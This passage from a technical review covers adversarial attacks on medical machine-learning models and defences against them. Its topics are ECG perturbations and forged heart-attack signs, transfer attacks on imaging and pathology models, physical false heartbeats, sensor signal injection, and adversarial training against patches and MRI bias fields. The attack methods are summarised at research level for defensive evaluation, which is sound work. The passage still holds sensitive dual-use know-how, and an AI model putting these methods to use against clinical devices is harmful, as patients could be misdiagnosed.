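The accuracy figures are slightly inflated. Shao and colleagues balanced the classes by copying the noise and atrial fibrillation recordings before splitting the data into training and test sets, so some test recordings probably had exact copies in the training set. This affects every method in the table, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. The F1 score, which gives the rare classes equal weight, was lower than accuracy, at 0.648 under SAP for adversarial training and 0.685 with distillation.

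Three years later, adversarial training was still the benchmark for new defences. Jia and Liao (2025) compared several defences on PTB-XL, a large public collection of 12-lead ECGs. Their method, *CPR*, was designed to need less computation in training. It splits each recording into one code for the shape of the heartbeat and another for the background, using a mask that marks the P wave, QRS complex and T wave. Training rewards the model for keeping the heartbeat code the same when the background changes.

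| Defence | Clean F1 | F1 under SAP | AUC under SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.687 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| CardioDefense (removes noise) | 0.801 | 0.384 | 0.629 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.764 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| Adversarial training with SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 | 0.856 |

Adversarial training had the best F1 and AUC under attack and barely reduced performance on clean recordings. The median filter barely helped, as expected against a change designed to look smooth, and CardioDefense made matters worse. Jia and Liao reasonably label the adversarial training result an "oracle" because the model trained on the same type of attack used in the test. Testing with a different attack would show how much of the lead depends on this match. They do not report the attack budget or number of steps behind the table, so its scores can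 be compared only with each other.

CPR has a proof that changes outside the mask don't affect the heartbeat code. The proof assumes a simplified linear encoder and doesn't cover changes to the heartbeat itself, which contains the diagnostic information. In the tests, CPR lost about a fifth of its F1 score under attack. The design is also fragile. When the researchers removed only the term that keeps the heartbeat code constant, F1 under attack dropped from 0.613 to 0.273, well below the undefended model.

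Jia and Liao also tested CPR on ECGs from a different collection without retraining it. Its F1 on unaltered recordings fell to 0.541, about the same as the undefended model's. The attack lowered F1 further, to 0.437 for CPR and 0.392 for the undefended model. In a hospital, the change of dataset would have hurt the defended model more than the attack did.

### Changes that imitate a heart attack

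In another December 2025 paper, *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) argue that tiny changes are the wrong threat to study when a cardiologist also reads the ECG. Their attack adds the same visible pattern, which looks like disease, to every patient's recording. An attacker could therefore prepare the pattern in advance, which might suit an attack through the recording hardware.

SCAR limits the change to the ECG signal to 0.1 millivolts in the limb leads and the first chest lead, and to 0.2 millivolts in the other chest leads. These limits are 10 to 20 times the 10-microvolt limit of earlier ECG attacks. The change must also stay below 15 Hz and vary smoothly over about 50 milliseconds. The method applies these limits to the gradient at every step, for the same reason that SAP includes smoothing in its calculation. On PTB-XL, SCAR fooled the network it was built on in 82.46% of cases.

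Although the attack did not target a particular diagnosis, 90.2% of the successful forgeries were classified as myocardial infarction (heart attack). In these, SCAR had raised the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. Cardiologists commonly treat a rise of about 0.1 millivolts, or 0.2 in some chest leads, as grounds for suspecting a heart attack. The budget is therefore large enough to add a real diagnostic sign to a healthy person's ECG. A model that classifies the altered trace as a heart attack may be reading it correctly, so SCAR is closer to forgery than to an adversarial example in the usual sense.

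This also limits how much to expect from adversarial training, because a model that learned to call such a trace normal might overlook real heart attacks with a slight ST rise. The better defence is to check that nobody has altered the recording, or to compare it with an earlier ECG from the same patient.

Jia and Liao tested three kinds of adversarial training. A PGD-trained model had a robustness of 90.2% against SCAR, while a SCAR-trained model had only 2.98% against noise attacks. A model trained on both kinds of example had 90.2% against SCAR and a clean accuracy of 71.2%. These robustness figures are probably not robust accuracy, because a model that is right on 71.2% of clean ECGs is unlikely to be right on 90.2% of attacked ones. They may measure how often the attack failed to change the model's answer. Jia and Liao also do not say whether they rebuilt SCAR against each defended model.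 If they reused the pattern made for the undefended model, the results are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows the defence.

The SCAR-trained model may have done poorly because SCAR is a single pattern, which a network can learn to ignore while remaining vulnerable to other changes. Shao and colleagues instead generated a new smoothed change for each recording at every training step, and their models also resisted PGD. The variety of the training examples seems to matter more than whether they look realistic.

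### Natural noise and small datasets

Resistance to an attack does not guarantee resistance to ordinary noise. Ma and Liang added random noise to the CPSC2018 test recordings at ten times the largest budget they considered imperceptible. The undefended network scored 69.33%. PGD training with a budget of 0.01 raised this to 77.33%, but budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 lowered it to 56.67% and 46.89%. Noise-to-signal regularization did best, at 82.44%. Electrode noise is far more common than an attack, so a developer who chose the training budget by robust accuracy alone could make the device worse in daily use.

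Some researchers use adversarial training mainly for this everyday kind of reliability. Yang and colleagues wanted to help small hospitals that have few ECGs from children. Their model checks whether the left ventricle, which pumps blood to the body, is weak, meaning that it ejects 40% or less of its blood with each beat. They had 124,265 recordings for training and 54,230 for testing, all from one large US children's hospital, and simulated a small hospital by training on a random 10%.

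Their method differs from plain PGD training in two ways. First, it attacks only the 30% of recordings on which the model is least certain, as measured by the entropy of its output, which is highest when the model gives "weak" and "healthy" equal probability. Second, it changes a compressed description of the ECG instead of the voltages. A separate network called an autoencoder turns each recording into this description. Twenty steps of PGD alter the description, and the autoencoder converts the result back into an ECG. Because the autoencoder was trained on real children's ECGs, its output should look more like a heartbeat than an ECG whose voltages were changed one by one.

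Yang and colleagues report that training on a tenth of the data gave competitive performance, particularly for some groups such as children with pacemakers. They compare their method with an ordinary network and with one trained on random noise in the four frequency bands listed earlier, using AUC and AUPRC, which suit a condition this rare. These comparisons test whether the model copes with scarce data and natural variation. They do not show that it would withstand an attacker who knows its weights and edits the voltages directly, because the attack used in training can only make changes that the autoencoder can produce.

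### Brain waves, pulse and glucose

All of these experiments used ECGs, and there are good reasons not to assume the same gains in robust accuracy for models that read other physiological signals.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. It has no repeating shape like the heartbeat, so clinicians have less to compare a suspicious trace with and may find a jagged change harder to spot. Real EEGs also contain fast activity that the ECG smoothing kernels would largely remove. This would make SAP too restrictive for testing an EEG model, because a defence that resisted it might still fail against faster changes that look natural in an EEG. EEG voltages are also much smaller than ECG voltages, often tens of microvolts, so the 10-microvolt limit from the ECG studies could be as large as much of the signal.

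Smartwatches measure the pulse with photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and records how much returns. Each beat produces one smooth hump with less detail than an ECG. Arm movements can produce waves at similar frequencies, so a study would need to measure robustness to movement separately from robustness to attack, as with noise on ECGs.

Many glucose monitors record one value every five minutes, so a model that uses the last two hours has only 24 readings. An attacker has far fewer values to change than in an ECG and would probably need to change each one more. These models often predict a future glucose level instead of a class, so robust accuracy does not apply. A useful test would measure how far an attack can move the prediction, in milligrams per decilitre, and how often that would lead to a wrong insulin dose or a missed warning of low blood sugar.

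## Attacks built on other models

An attacker who can't see a medical model's weights can still try a transfer attack built on a surrogate model. In the broadest medical test of defended models, such attacks lowered the accuracy of PGD-trained image classifiers by less than five points. However, that test used only one surrogate design for classification, and most medical studies of transfer attacks have targeted undefended models.

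### Why a change made on one model fools another

The linear model used earlier to explain PGD shows how this can happen. Its weights are (1, 4), so it gives a patient with signal values (0.9, 0.1) a score of 1.3. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 0.3 does not know these weights and trains a surrogate whose weights are (2, 3). Both surrogate weights are positive, so the attack lowers both values by 0.3. This is also the worst change for the target, whose score falls to −0.2. If the surrogate's weights were (3, −1), the attack would lower the first value but raise the second, and the target's score would rise to 2.2.

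For linear models, only the signs of the surrogate's weights matter, and they do not all have to match. If they match on a share a of the target's total absolute weight, the attack lowers the target's score by:

ε‖w‖₁ · (2a − 1)

In the earlier example of a colour image with 150,528 values, a white-box attack could shift the score by about 24. An attack built on a surrogate whose signs match the target's on 60% of the weight would still shift it by almost 5. With so many inputs, an attack can transfer between two models that are only slightly alike.

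Models trained on the same images tend to resemble each other because they learn many of the same weak features. A shared design or shared starting weights can make them more alike. Many medical models start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Developers fine-tune these weights on scans, and an attacker can download the same starting weights.

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) measured how much starting weights affect attacks built on a surrogate model. They trained two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on fundus photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. None of the target models had adversarial training. The attacks were FGSM and PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about two and a half brightness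 levels. The table shows the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both designs, when target and surrogate had the same kind of starting weights.

| Images | Starting weights | No attack | Surrogate of same design | Surrogate of different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| | Random | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-ray | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| | Random | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
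| Lymph node | ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| | Random | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On the eye photographs, an attacker who had never seen the target's weights reduced its AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, as a white-box attack might. A drop this large required a surrogate pretrained on ImageNet, like the target. A randomly initialized surrogate of the same design reduced the AUC only to 0.80. In a separate test on randomly initialized eye models, the researchers shuffled the positions of the altered values to check that the pattern of the change mattered and not just its size. The shuffled changes lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

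On the lymph node images, ImageNet weights instead made the target harder to attack. They also did not improve clean AUC there, whereas they raised it by 0.08 on eye photographs and 0.03 on X-rays. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks that benefit more from ImageNet also keep more of the features learned from it, and so stay more alike. This would explain the pattern, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

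Keeping the training data private gives some protection. When the surrogate for a randomly initialized eye model trained on different patients, the target's AUC under attack was 0.56 instead of 0.44. When the surrogate trained on half as many of those patients, the target's AUC was 0.75. Private data gave much less protection to a small model built on public weights. The AUC of a target fine-tuned from ImageNet weights on about 3,900 eye photographs fell from 0.88 to 0.13, even though the surrogate had trained on none of the same patients. A hospital that adapts a public network to its own scans could plausibly face this situation.

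Bortsova and colleagues recommend that, in addition to an explicit defence, developers use less common designs, avoid pretrained weights where they can and disclose less about how the system works. Avoiding pretrained weights can greatly reduce performance on clean images. The same small eye model trained from random weights was almost unaffected by the attack, but its clean AUC was only 0.61, a larger loss than adversarial training caused in most of the imaging tests.

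### What adversarial training should do

A change made on a surrogate is one of the changes that adversarial training is meant to cover, as long as it stays within the budget. If δₛ is that change and θ stands for the target's weights, then:

L(θ, x + δₛ, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Adversarial training is meant to reduce the right-hand side. If it does, it limits the damage from every surrogate, including those the developer has never seen. In the linear example, a target with weights (1, 0) scores at least 0.6 on this patient whichever surrogate the attacker builds. The argument does not cover transfer attacks with a larger budget.

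Robust accuracy should be at least as high under a transfer attack as under a white-box attack with the same budget. If it is lower, the white-box attack has missed input changes that cause errors, and gradient masking is the first explanation to suspect.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this reversal in networks trained on one-step attacks. They attacked ImageNet classifiers with a variant of FGSM that pushes each image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, using a budget of 16/256. The surrogate for the transfer attack was an ordinary Inception v4 network. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 images that each target misclassified.

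| Target | Training | White-box error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 69.6 | 43.8 |
| | One-step adversarial | 26.6 | 36.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 50.7 | 38.0 |
| | One-step adversarial | 21.4 | 31.0 |

The white-box attack did more damage than the transfer attack to the ordinary networks, as expected, but less to the defended ones. Training had made the loss bend sharply close to each image, so the gradient at the image pointed in a direction that was unhelpful to the attacker. The gradient had not vanished, as its average size was 0.17 in the defended Inception v3 and 0.10 in the ordinary one. But the changes found by one-step and multi-step attacks were much less alike after the training, with an average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions agree) of 0.02 instead of 0.13.

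The defended network had partly learned to make the attack used in its own training fail, which also made it a worse surrogate for attacking other models. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of images altered with the ordinary Inception v3 and 31.1% of those altered with the defended version.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples made on other, already trained networks. Because those networks' weights never change, the model in training cannot weaken the attacks built on them. Using several networks also gives it more varied attacks to learn from. The researchers prove, under certain assumptions, that a model which resists attacks built on the networks used in training will have limited error against attacks built on a new one, provided the new attacks aren't much stronger on average. One of their networks won the first round of a 2017 competition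 in which teams attacked each other's defences without seeing the weights.

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that, even on ordinary photographs, the method converged more slowly and was slightly less accurate than standard adversarial training. An attack that takes a small random step before its single gradient step could still get around it. For a medical developer, the obvious ensemble would be the public networks that an attacker is likely to download, each fine-tuned on public scans. The medical studies below do not test this ensemble.

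PGD training addresses the same problem by using a stronger attack in the training loop, so the reversal should be less common in PGD-trained models. But some of the PGD-trained ECG networks in the previous section did much worse under smooth changes than under PGD, so smooth changes made on a surrogate might also do more damage to such networks than white-box PGD does.

### Tests on undefended medical models

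Pathology is the clearest recent case of many systems depending on a few public networks. Many of its diagnostic tools use a foundation model, a large network trained on a vast collection of tissue images, as their first stage. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed a single noise pattern that an attacker can add to any tissue image. None of the seven public models they attacked is described as adversarially trained.

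A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a small classifier predicts the diagnosis from them. The attack uses repeated PGD steps to make the altered image's features as different as possible from the original's, so it requires no knowledge of the classifier. Wang and colleagues built the pattern on one model, UNI2-h, using 900 images of colorectal tissue and about 13 minutes on a single graphics card. They then added it to new images from nine tissue classes.

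UNI2-h's accuracy under attack was 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing if the classes were equally common. Among the models the attacker had not used, Virchow2's accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.42% to 48.69%. Random noise with the same limit had almost no effect.

Attacks can overfit to the surrogate, much as a model can overfit to its training data. Wang and colleagues reduced this overfitting by randomly masking parts of the pattern and ignoring some of the gradients while building it. Without these steps, the pattern did more damage to the surrogate, UNI2-h, and less to the other models. Rotating between several surrogates made the damage more even across unseen models but reduced it on each surrogate.

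With a universal pattern, an attacker doesn't need a patient's image in advance. A pattern tailored to individual images reduced accuracy on those images to 0.00% but left it at 95.00% on others. The universal pattern was less effective on images from a separate collection of tumours, where accuracy fell by about 20%.

The budget was 20/255, two and a half times the largest used in most of the imaging tests above. Training a model at 8/255 would not assure robustness to perturbations this large. Wang and colleagues propose using their patterns in adversarial training to "vaccinate" pathology models, but did not test this. As with the SCAR-trained ECG model, one fixed pattern might not be enough, so developers would probably need to generate new ones throughout training.

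They also argue that proprietary diagnostic systems are at risk. Their experiments support this for products that use one of these public models unchanged. Fine-tuning the model on private slides might reduce the damage, although it did little to protect the small eye model in Bortsova and colleagues' tests.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering 3,500 combinations of models, attacks, budgets and medical datasets. It also describes no defended targets, which makes it less informative than its size suggests. The researchers transferred attacks among four convolutional networks and, separately, among three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Average success was between 72.0% and 82.4% for convolutional pairs and between 91.1% and 93.4% for transformer pairs.

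Curl and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model misclassifies the altered image. But they used ImageNet networks without fine-tuning them on medical images, and a network that has never learned to recognize skin lesions will probably misclassify most of them without an attack. The results fit this explanation, since average success against the convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% when the perturbation budget rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. The error rate on unaltered images would show how much of the apparent success came from the attacks.

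The comparison's most successful method combined gradients from every model in a family and succeeded in 92.3% of transfer tests, while the other methods all reached about 81%. But the targets belonged to the same families, so the combined gradients seem to have included the target's own, which would make the attack partly white-box.

For ECGs, the March 2026 preprint *Beyond Input Stability* reports that a transfer attack reduced a classifier's recall, or sensitivity, for arrhythmias from 96.2% to 45.3%. The model would miss about 55 of every 100 abnormal heartbeats instead of 4. For this classifier, the result supports the preprint's conclusion that keeping a model secret is not a sufficient defence. The abstract mentions no adversarial training of the target and gives no perturbation budget, so the figures can't be compared with those for defended ECG networks.

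The target was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. Although FGSM is normally a white-box attack, it did less damage than the transfer attack, leaving recall at 50.9%. A forest's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM cannot use it directly. The attack labelled FGSM must have taken its gradients from a substitute model, so both attacks were probably transfer attacks of different strengths. In a neural network, the same result would suggest gradient masking.

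### Tests on defended medical models

Dong and colleagues tested adversarially trained medical models against transfer attacks. They built PGD attacks on MobileNetV2 and used them against the ResNet-18 networks whose white-box results appear earlier. The table compares the results, in percent, for the undefended and PGD-trained networks. The transfer and white-box attacks both used 20 steps.

| Task | Budget | Undefended, transfer | PGD-trained, transfer | PGD-trained, white-box PGD |
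|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, two classes | none | 71.3 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| | 4/255 | 27.9 | 56.7 | 52.6 |
| | 8/255 | 10.4 | 55.8 | 43.3 |
| Eye, four grades | none | 50.0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| | 4/255 | 27.9 | 46.3 | 36.7 |
| | 8/255 | 18.7 | 44.6 | 30.0 |
| Skin, two classes | none | 64.9 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| | 4/255 | 35.3 | 59.1 | 48.4 |
| | 8/255 | 21.2 | 58.1 | 35.1 |
| Skin, several classes | none | 60.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
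| | 4/255 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| | 8/255 | 38.5 | 47.5 | 22.4 |

The transfer attack lowered the defended network's accuracy by at most 4.5 points, even at 8/255. It always did less damage than the white-box attack, so the results show no sign of the reversal that Tramèr and colleagues found.

How much a hospital would gain from adversarial training depends on the task. On the two-class eye photographs at 8/255, it raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 10.4% to 55.8%, but a classifier that always predicts the same class scores 54.5% or 58.3%. On skin lesions with several classes, the defended and undefended networks were equally accurate at 4/255. At 2/255, the undefended network was more accurate, with 55.6% against 51.5%, because the attack lowered its accuracy less than adversarial training had lowered the defended network's accuracy on clean images. A developer worried only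 about small attacks from this surrogate would have had no reason to defend the skin-lesion model.

Models that outline structures again did best. The attacks were built on SegNet and used against U-Net, a different network for the same task. At 8/255, the defended lung model had a Dice score of 0.980, compared with 0.981 on clean images, while the undefended model fell from 0.988 to 0.856. For skin lesions, the defended model scored 0.860 and the undefended one 0.780.

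A model can do well against transferred attacks and still have a serious weakness. When Dong and colleagues transferred PGD examples to the HAT-trained ResNet-18 at 8/255, it kept 40.8% accuracy on the four eye grades, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 1.7%. An attacker with a better surrogate could do far more damage than the transfer test suggests.

Such an attacker has several options that Dong and colleagues did not try. PGD is not the best choice for transfer, because its repeated steps can tailor the change too closely to the surrogate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) compared attacks on networks that outline structures in 3D scans. FGSM transferred better than the repeated pixel attacks, although it did less damage to the surrogate. Attacks that altered the scan's frequency components worked well both against the surrogate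 and in transfer.

The attacker could also use a defended surrogate, which may have learned features closer to those of a defended target. The evidence comes from ordinary photographs. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness, took one surrogate from each tenth of the ranking and attacked the other defended models. The surrogate's robustness was not a significant factor in how well its attacks transferred. If the same is true of medical models, an attacker would not need a surrogate as robust as the target.

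White-box results therefore give a safer estimate of a defended medical model's accuracy against a skilled transfer attacker. For the PGD-trained network on two-class skin lesions at 8/255, the safer estimate is its 34.8% accuracy under AutoAttack rather than its 58.1% accuracy against this one surrogate.

The evidence for defended ECG models is less direct, because the SPSA attack that Ma and Liang used queries the target itself rather than a surrogate. Their PGD-trained small network, like the convolutional one in the previous section, was about as accurate under SPSA (58%) as under 100-step PGD (57%) at a budget of 0.1. This similarity makes gradient masking unlikely, at least at that budget, and gives some reason to expect that transfer attacks would do no more damage than white-box ones, though this is an inference.

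Public networks could receive adversarial training before developers fine-tune them. Bortsova and colleagues cite Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that adversarial training on ImageNet made networks more robust to white-box attacks after a second round of adversarial training on CIFAR images. Bortsova and colleagues regard the effect of this initial training on transfer attacks as an open question. A robust public network could protect every product built on it, but it could also make those products more alike, so that an attack that defeated one would be more likely to defeat the rest.

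## Attacks through sensors and the physical world

Unlike the transfer attacks in the previous section, physical attacks often exceed the perturbation budget that a developer could train for. A patch stuck on a camera lens or a voltage added to an ECG cable can change part of the input far more than this budget allows. In tests on faces and road signs, PGD training gave limited protection against such changes. Training on simulated physical changes worked much better, but most of the evidence comes from software simulations and from outside medicine.

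### Why the training budget doesn't cover them

A patch can turn a black pixel white, which is a change of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale. PGD training with a budget of 4/255 prepares a model for changes up to about one sixty-fourth as large. The patch can be small, such as a 50-by-50-pixel square that covers 5% of a 224-by-224 image.

Switching to an L2 budget doesn't solve the problem. If the patch changes each of its 7,500 colour values by half the brightness range, the L2 norm of the change is √7,500 × 0.5, or about 43. This is seven times the norm of a 4/255 change to the whole image.

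A false heartbeat has the same effect on an ECG. A ten-second recording from one lead, at 360 readings a second, has 3,600 readings. A false beat lasting a fifth of a second changes 72 of them, or 2%. If the beat is 0.19 high on a signal scaled from 0 to 1, its height is 19 times a perturbation budget of 0.01.

Raising the budget to cover such changes would defeat the purpose, because an attacker who could change every pixel by 1 could replace the whole scan. Physical attackers face other limits instead. A patch has to stay in one place, and a signal injected into a cable has to pass the device's filters and may arrive slightly early or late. Uneven lighting multiplies the brightness of an image, so it changes bright areas more than dark ones. If T(x; c) is the input after a physical change with settings c, the attacker is looking for:

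max over allowed c of L(θ, T(x; c), y)

PGD training limits this loss only if T(x; c) stays within ε of x. Even then, it may not protect the model, and some PGD-trained ECG models remained vulnerable to smooth changes in the signal.

### False heartbeats on a real recording

In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested an ECG attack on a person, not just in software. The target network sorts single heartbeats into five classes and classified 93.4% of test beats correctly. The attack adds a short waveform, called an adversarial beat, to make the network report an abnormal heartbeat. One version imitates premature beats that start above the ventricles, and the other imitates those that start in the ventricles.

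An attacker can't tailor the change to each heartbeat, because the beat ends before the calculation could finish. Ono and colleagues therefore designed each waveform to be used on all heartbeats and to work despite small timing errors and a filter that passes only 0.5 to 50 Hz. These requirements made the waveforms large, with heights of 0.19 and 0.40 on the 0-to-1 scale. In software, they produced the intended wrong answer 65.4% and 56.2% of the time.

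The physical version was far less successful. The researchers recorded a volunteer's healthy heart through a chest electrode while a second device added the false waveform to the signal. Each two-minute trial contained 40 injections. Averaged over ten trials, the attack produced about five extra beats of the first kind (a 12% success rate) or three of the second (8%).

The network's ordinary mistakes were a bigger problem than the attack. Without any injection, the network reported 11.6 false premature beats of the first kind per trial, which would already have misled a doctor who acted on them. The attack raised this to 16.4.

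Ono and colleagues suggest hardware noise and imprecise scaling of the waveform as reasons for the low success rate. The attack was also white-box, so it required the model's weights. A patient who wanted to hide an arrhythmia to avoid the cost of treatment would have the recorder but probably not the weights, so the researchers consider hospital staff the most likely attackers. They did not test a defence, but they say an ECG specialist looking at the trace would become suspicious.

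A developer could try passing false beats of varied shape and timing through the device's own filter, then adding them to the training data. But if a false beat looks enough like a real premature beat, training the model to label it normal could make it miss the real ones, as with the forged heart attacks in the ECG section.

### Signals injected into sensors

An attacker may not need to touch a medical device to interfere with it. In 2013, Kune and colleagues showed that electromagnetic signals could disturb ECG measurements and make implanted heart devices deliver unnecessary shocks. *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling* (2022) explains that such sensors are exposed because their analogue signals are often only a few millivolts, so interfering with them takes less power than interfering with digital signals of several volts. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging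 Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reviews similar work, including an attack that changed temperature sensor readings from up to 16.2 metres away without setting off temperature alarms. Attackers can also use light to falsify infusion pump measurements, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019).

These attacks falsify the reading itself, so they don't depend on a weakness in machine learning and would also defeat a simple alarm that sounds above a fixed heart rate. Adversarial training helps when the input still contains the evidence for the right answer but the model fails to use it. If the injected signal has replaced that evidence, no set of weights can recover it.

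Attackers could insert false data into commercial devices at many points. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) examined 15 devices with US approval and judged 11 of them open to false data through connected equipment. The entry points included portable monitors and Bluetooth for an ECG analysis platform, the endoscope camera for a system that looks for gut lesions, and, for a retinopathy detector, a camera supplied with a Windows 7 computer. The study analysed known vulnerabilities and does not show that anyone has carried out these attacks. Many of them would also go through a network or operating system, so they count as digital attacks in this report.

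Mitra and colleagues also cite a finding that over 80% of reported adverse events with such devices involved problems acquiring data, such as missing or wrong readings. Those reports concern faults in general, but they suggest that a model able to cope with bad sensor data would be useful even if nobody attacked it.

### PGD training against spectacles and stickers

The clearest test of standard adversarial training against physical attacks comes from *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019), which simulated stickers on stop signs and patterned spectacle frames that covered 6.5% of each face image.

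None of the PGD-trained face models stayed above 40% accuracy once the spectacle attack was strong enough, although the ordinary model was 98.94% accurate on unaltered faces. Under the stop sign attack, even the best PGD-trained model fell below 50% accuracy, and most did little better than an undefended model.

These models had learned to resist the attack used in their training, but the spectacles were a different attack. Under 20-step PGD with changes of up to eight brightness levels, one of the face models scored 73.62%, while the ordinary model scored 0%.

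Wu and colleagues then changed only the attack used in adversarial training. For each training image, the method slides a grey rectangle over it to find where the rectangle raises the loss most. PGD then fills that area with the most damaging pattern it can find. The rectangle covered about 10% of a face or 5% of a road sign, and the changes inside it could be very large.

Accuracy under the sticker attack rose above 90%. It was about 85% with a quicker method that used gradients to shortlist positions for the training rectangles. The test set held only 40 images, all of stop signs, so a model that always answered "stop sign" would have scored 100%. The defended model was also about 95% accurate on the full set of 16 signs, so it was not doing that. Training on rectangles also helped against spectacle frames, which are not rectangular, so the simulated change did not have to match the real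 one exactly.

More recent work extends this to object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted one model to resist both patches and patterned clothing that hides its wearer from the detector. Training on patches alone left the detector weak against the clothing. Doubling the patch size reduced robustness, probably because the larger patches covered too much of each object.

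Their solution combined a small patch of almost unlimited strength with an ordinary change of up to 4/255 across the whole image. The defended detector's average precision, a measure of how well it finds objects without false alarms, was 60.2% against one kind of adversarial clothing and 56.4% against another. The first score was 29.7 points above that of the best earlier defence.

The study also found that ordinary L∞ training made models somewhat more robust to patches. PGD training therefore gives some protection against physical attacks, but developers who expect such attacks can do much better by simulating them during training. For medical models, they would need to simulate what can go wrong in that setting, such as a mark on a fundus camera's lens. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested medical images.

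### From the screen to the camera

Wu and colleagues pasted their stickers onto digital images. They argue that their results are therefore a lower bound on robustness to physical stickers, because a printed sticker also has to work from different angles and distances. *AdvScene* (2026) adds sensor noise and changes in light to the conditions under which a patch must work.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) supports the argument with a direct comparison of how confidently two detectors recognized objects with no patch, with a patch added in software, and with the same patch printed and photographed.

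| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Printing removed about four fifths of the patch's effect on the first detector and three quarters of its effect on the second. The false heartbeats lost a similar share of their success when the attack moved from software to hardware.

These losses are not a reliable defence. The patches in the comparison came from methods that worked on digital images, but an attacker can design a patch to work across many simulated angles, sizes and lighting conditions, which *AdvScene* describes as common practice. A digital test also gives a lower bound only for the attacks it includes, since a sticker of another shape or in another place might do more damage.

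Evaluations still simulate physical attacks digitally. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026) adds all its patches digitally and explains that "physical" refers to the type of attacker considered. A hospital buying a model defended against physical attacks should therefore ask whether anyone has tested it on camera images of printed patches.

### Training on simulated scanner faults

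The best-documented medical example of this kind of training deals with a natural fault in MRI scanners. The scanner's magnetic field is never perfectly even, so the same tissue can look brighter on one side of the image than on the other. Radiologists call this gradual change in brightness a bias field. In *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a U-Net to outline the muscle of the left ventricle, using the bias fields that most disrupted its predictions.

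The method multiplies the image by a field Φ, which has one value for each pixel:

x′ = x · Φ(c), with |Φ − 1| ≤ 0.3

The settings c are a grid of 4 by 4 control points, and the software draws a smooth surface through them. A pixel with a brightness of 150 can end up anywhere from 105 to 195, a change eleven times as large as a budget of 4/255 would allow. But the attacker chooses only 16 numbers, while the researchers' images have 16,384 pixels. The attacker therefore cannot brighten one pixel much more than its neighbour, and the heart keeps its shape.

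In each training step, the network first outlines the muscle on the original image. With the weights fixed, the method starts from random control points and uses the gradient to move them in the direction that changes this outline most. It then rescales the field to keep it within the 30% limit. Finally, it updates the weights to reduce both the usual loss and the difference between the outlines on the original and altered images.

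Chen and colleagues measure the difference between the two outlines with the KL divergence that TRADES uses, plus a term that compares the outlines' edges. Their search took one gradient step, which they found sufficient. The search needs no correct outline from a doctor, so it also works on unlabelled scans.

They tested it on a public collection of heart scans from 100 people. Doctors' outlines are expensive, so the first test trained the network on labelled scans from only one or three people. The table shows the average Dice score on scans from 20 other people. All versions also trained on scans that were randomly rotated, stretched and changed in brightness. "Adversarial noise" means small changes to individual pixels.

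| Added to training | One labelled person | Three labelled people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.560 | 0.796 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.570 | 0.811 |
| Adversarial bias fields | 0.650 | 0.826 |
| Adversarial noise, with unlabelled scans | 0.625 | 0.826 |
| Adversarial bias fields, with unlabelled scans | 0.692 | 0.830 |

With one labelled person, bias fields added 0.09 to the Dice score and noise added 0.01. With three labelled people, the methods' results were much closer. In the second test, the network trained only on healthy hearts and then outlined diseased ones.

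| Test group | Nothing further | Adversarial noise | Adversarial bias fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.831 | 0.843 | 0.871 |
| Thickened heart muscle | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.890 |
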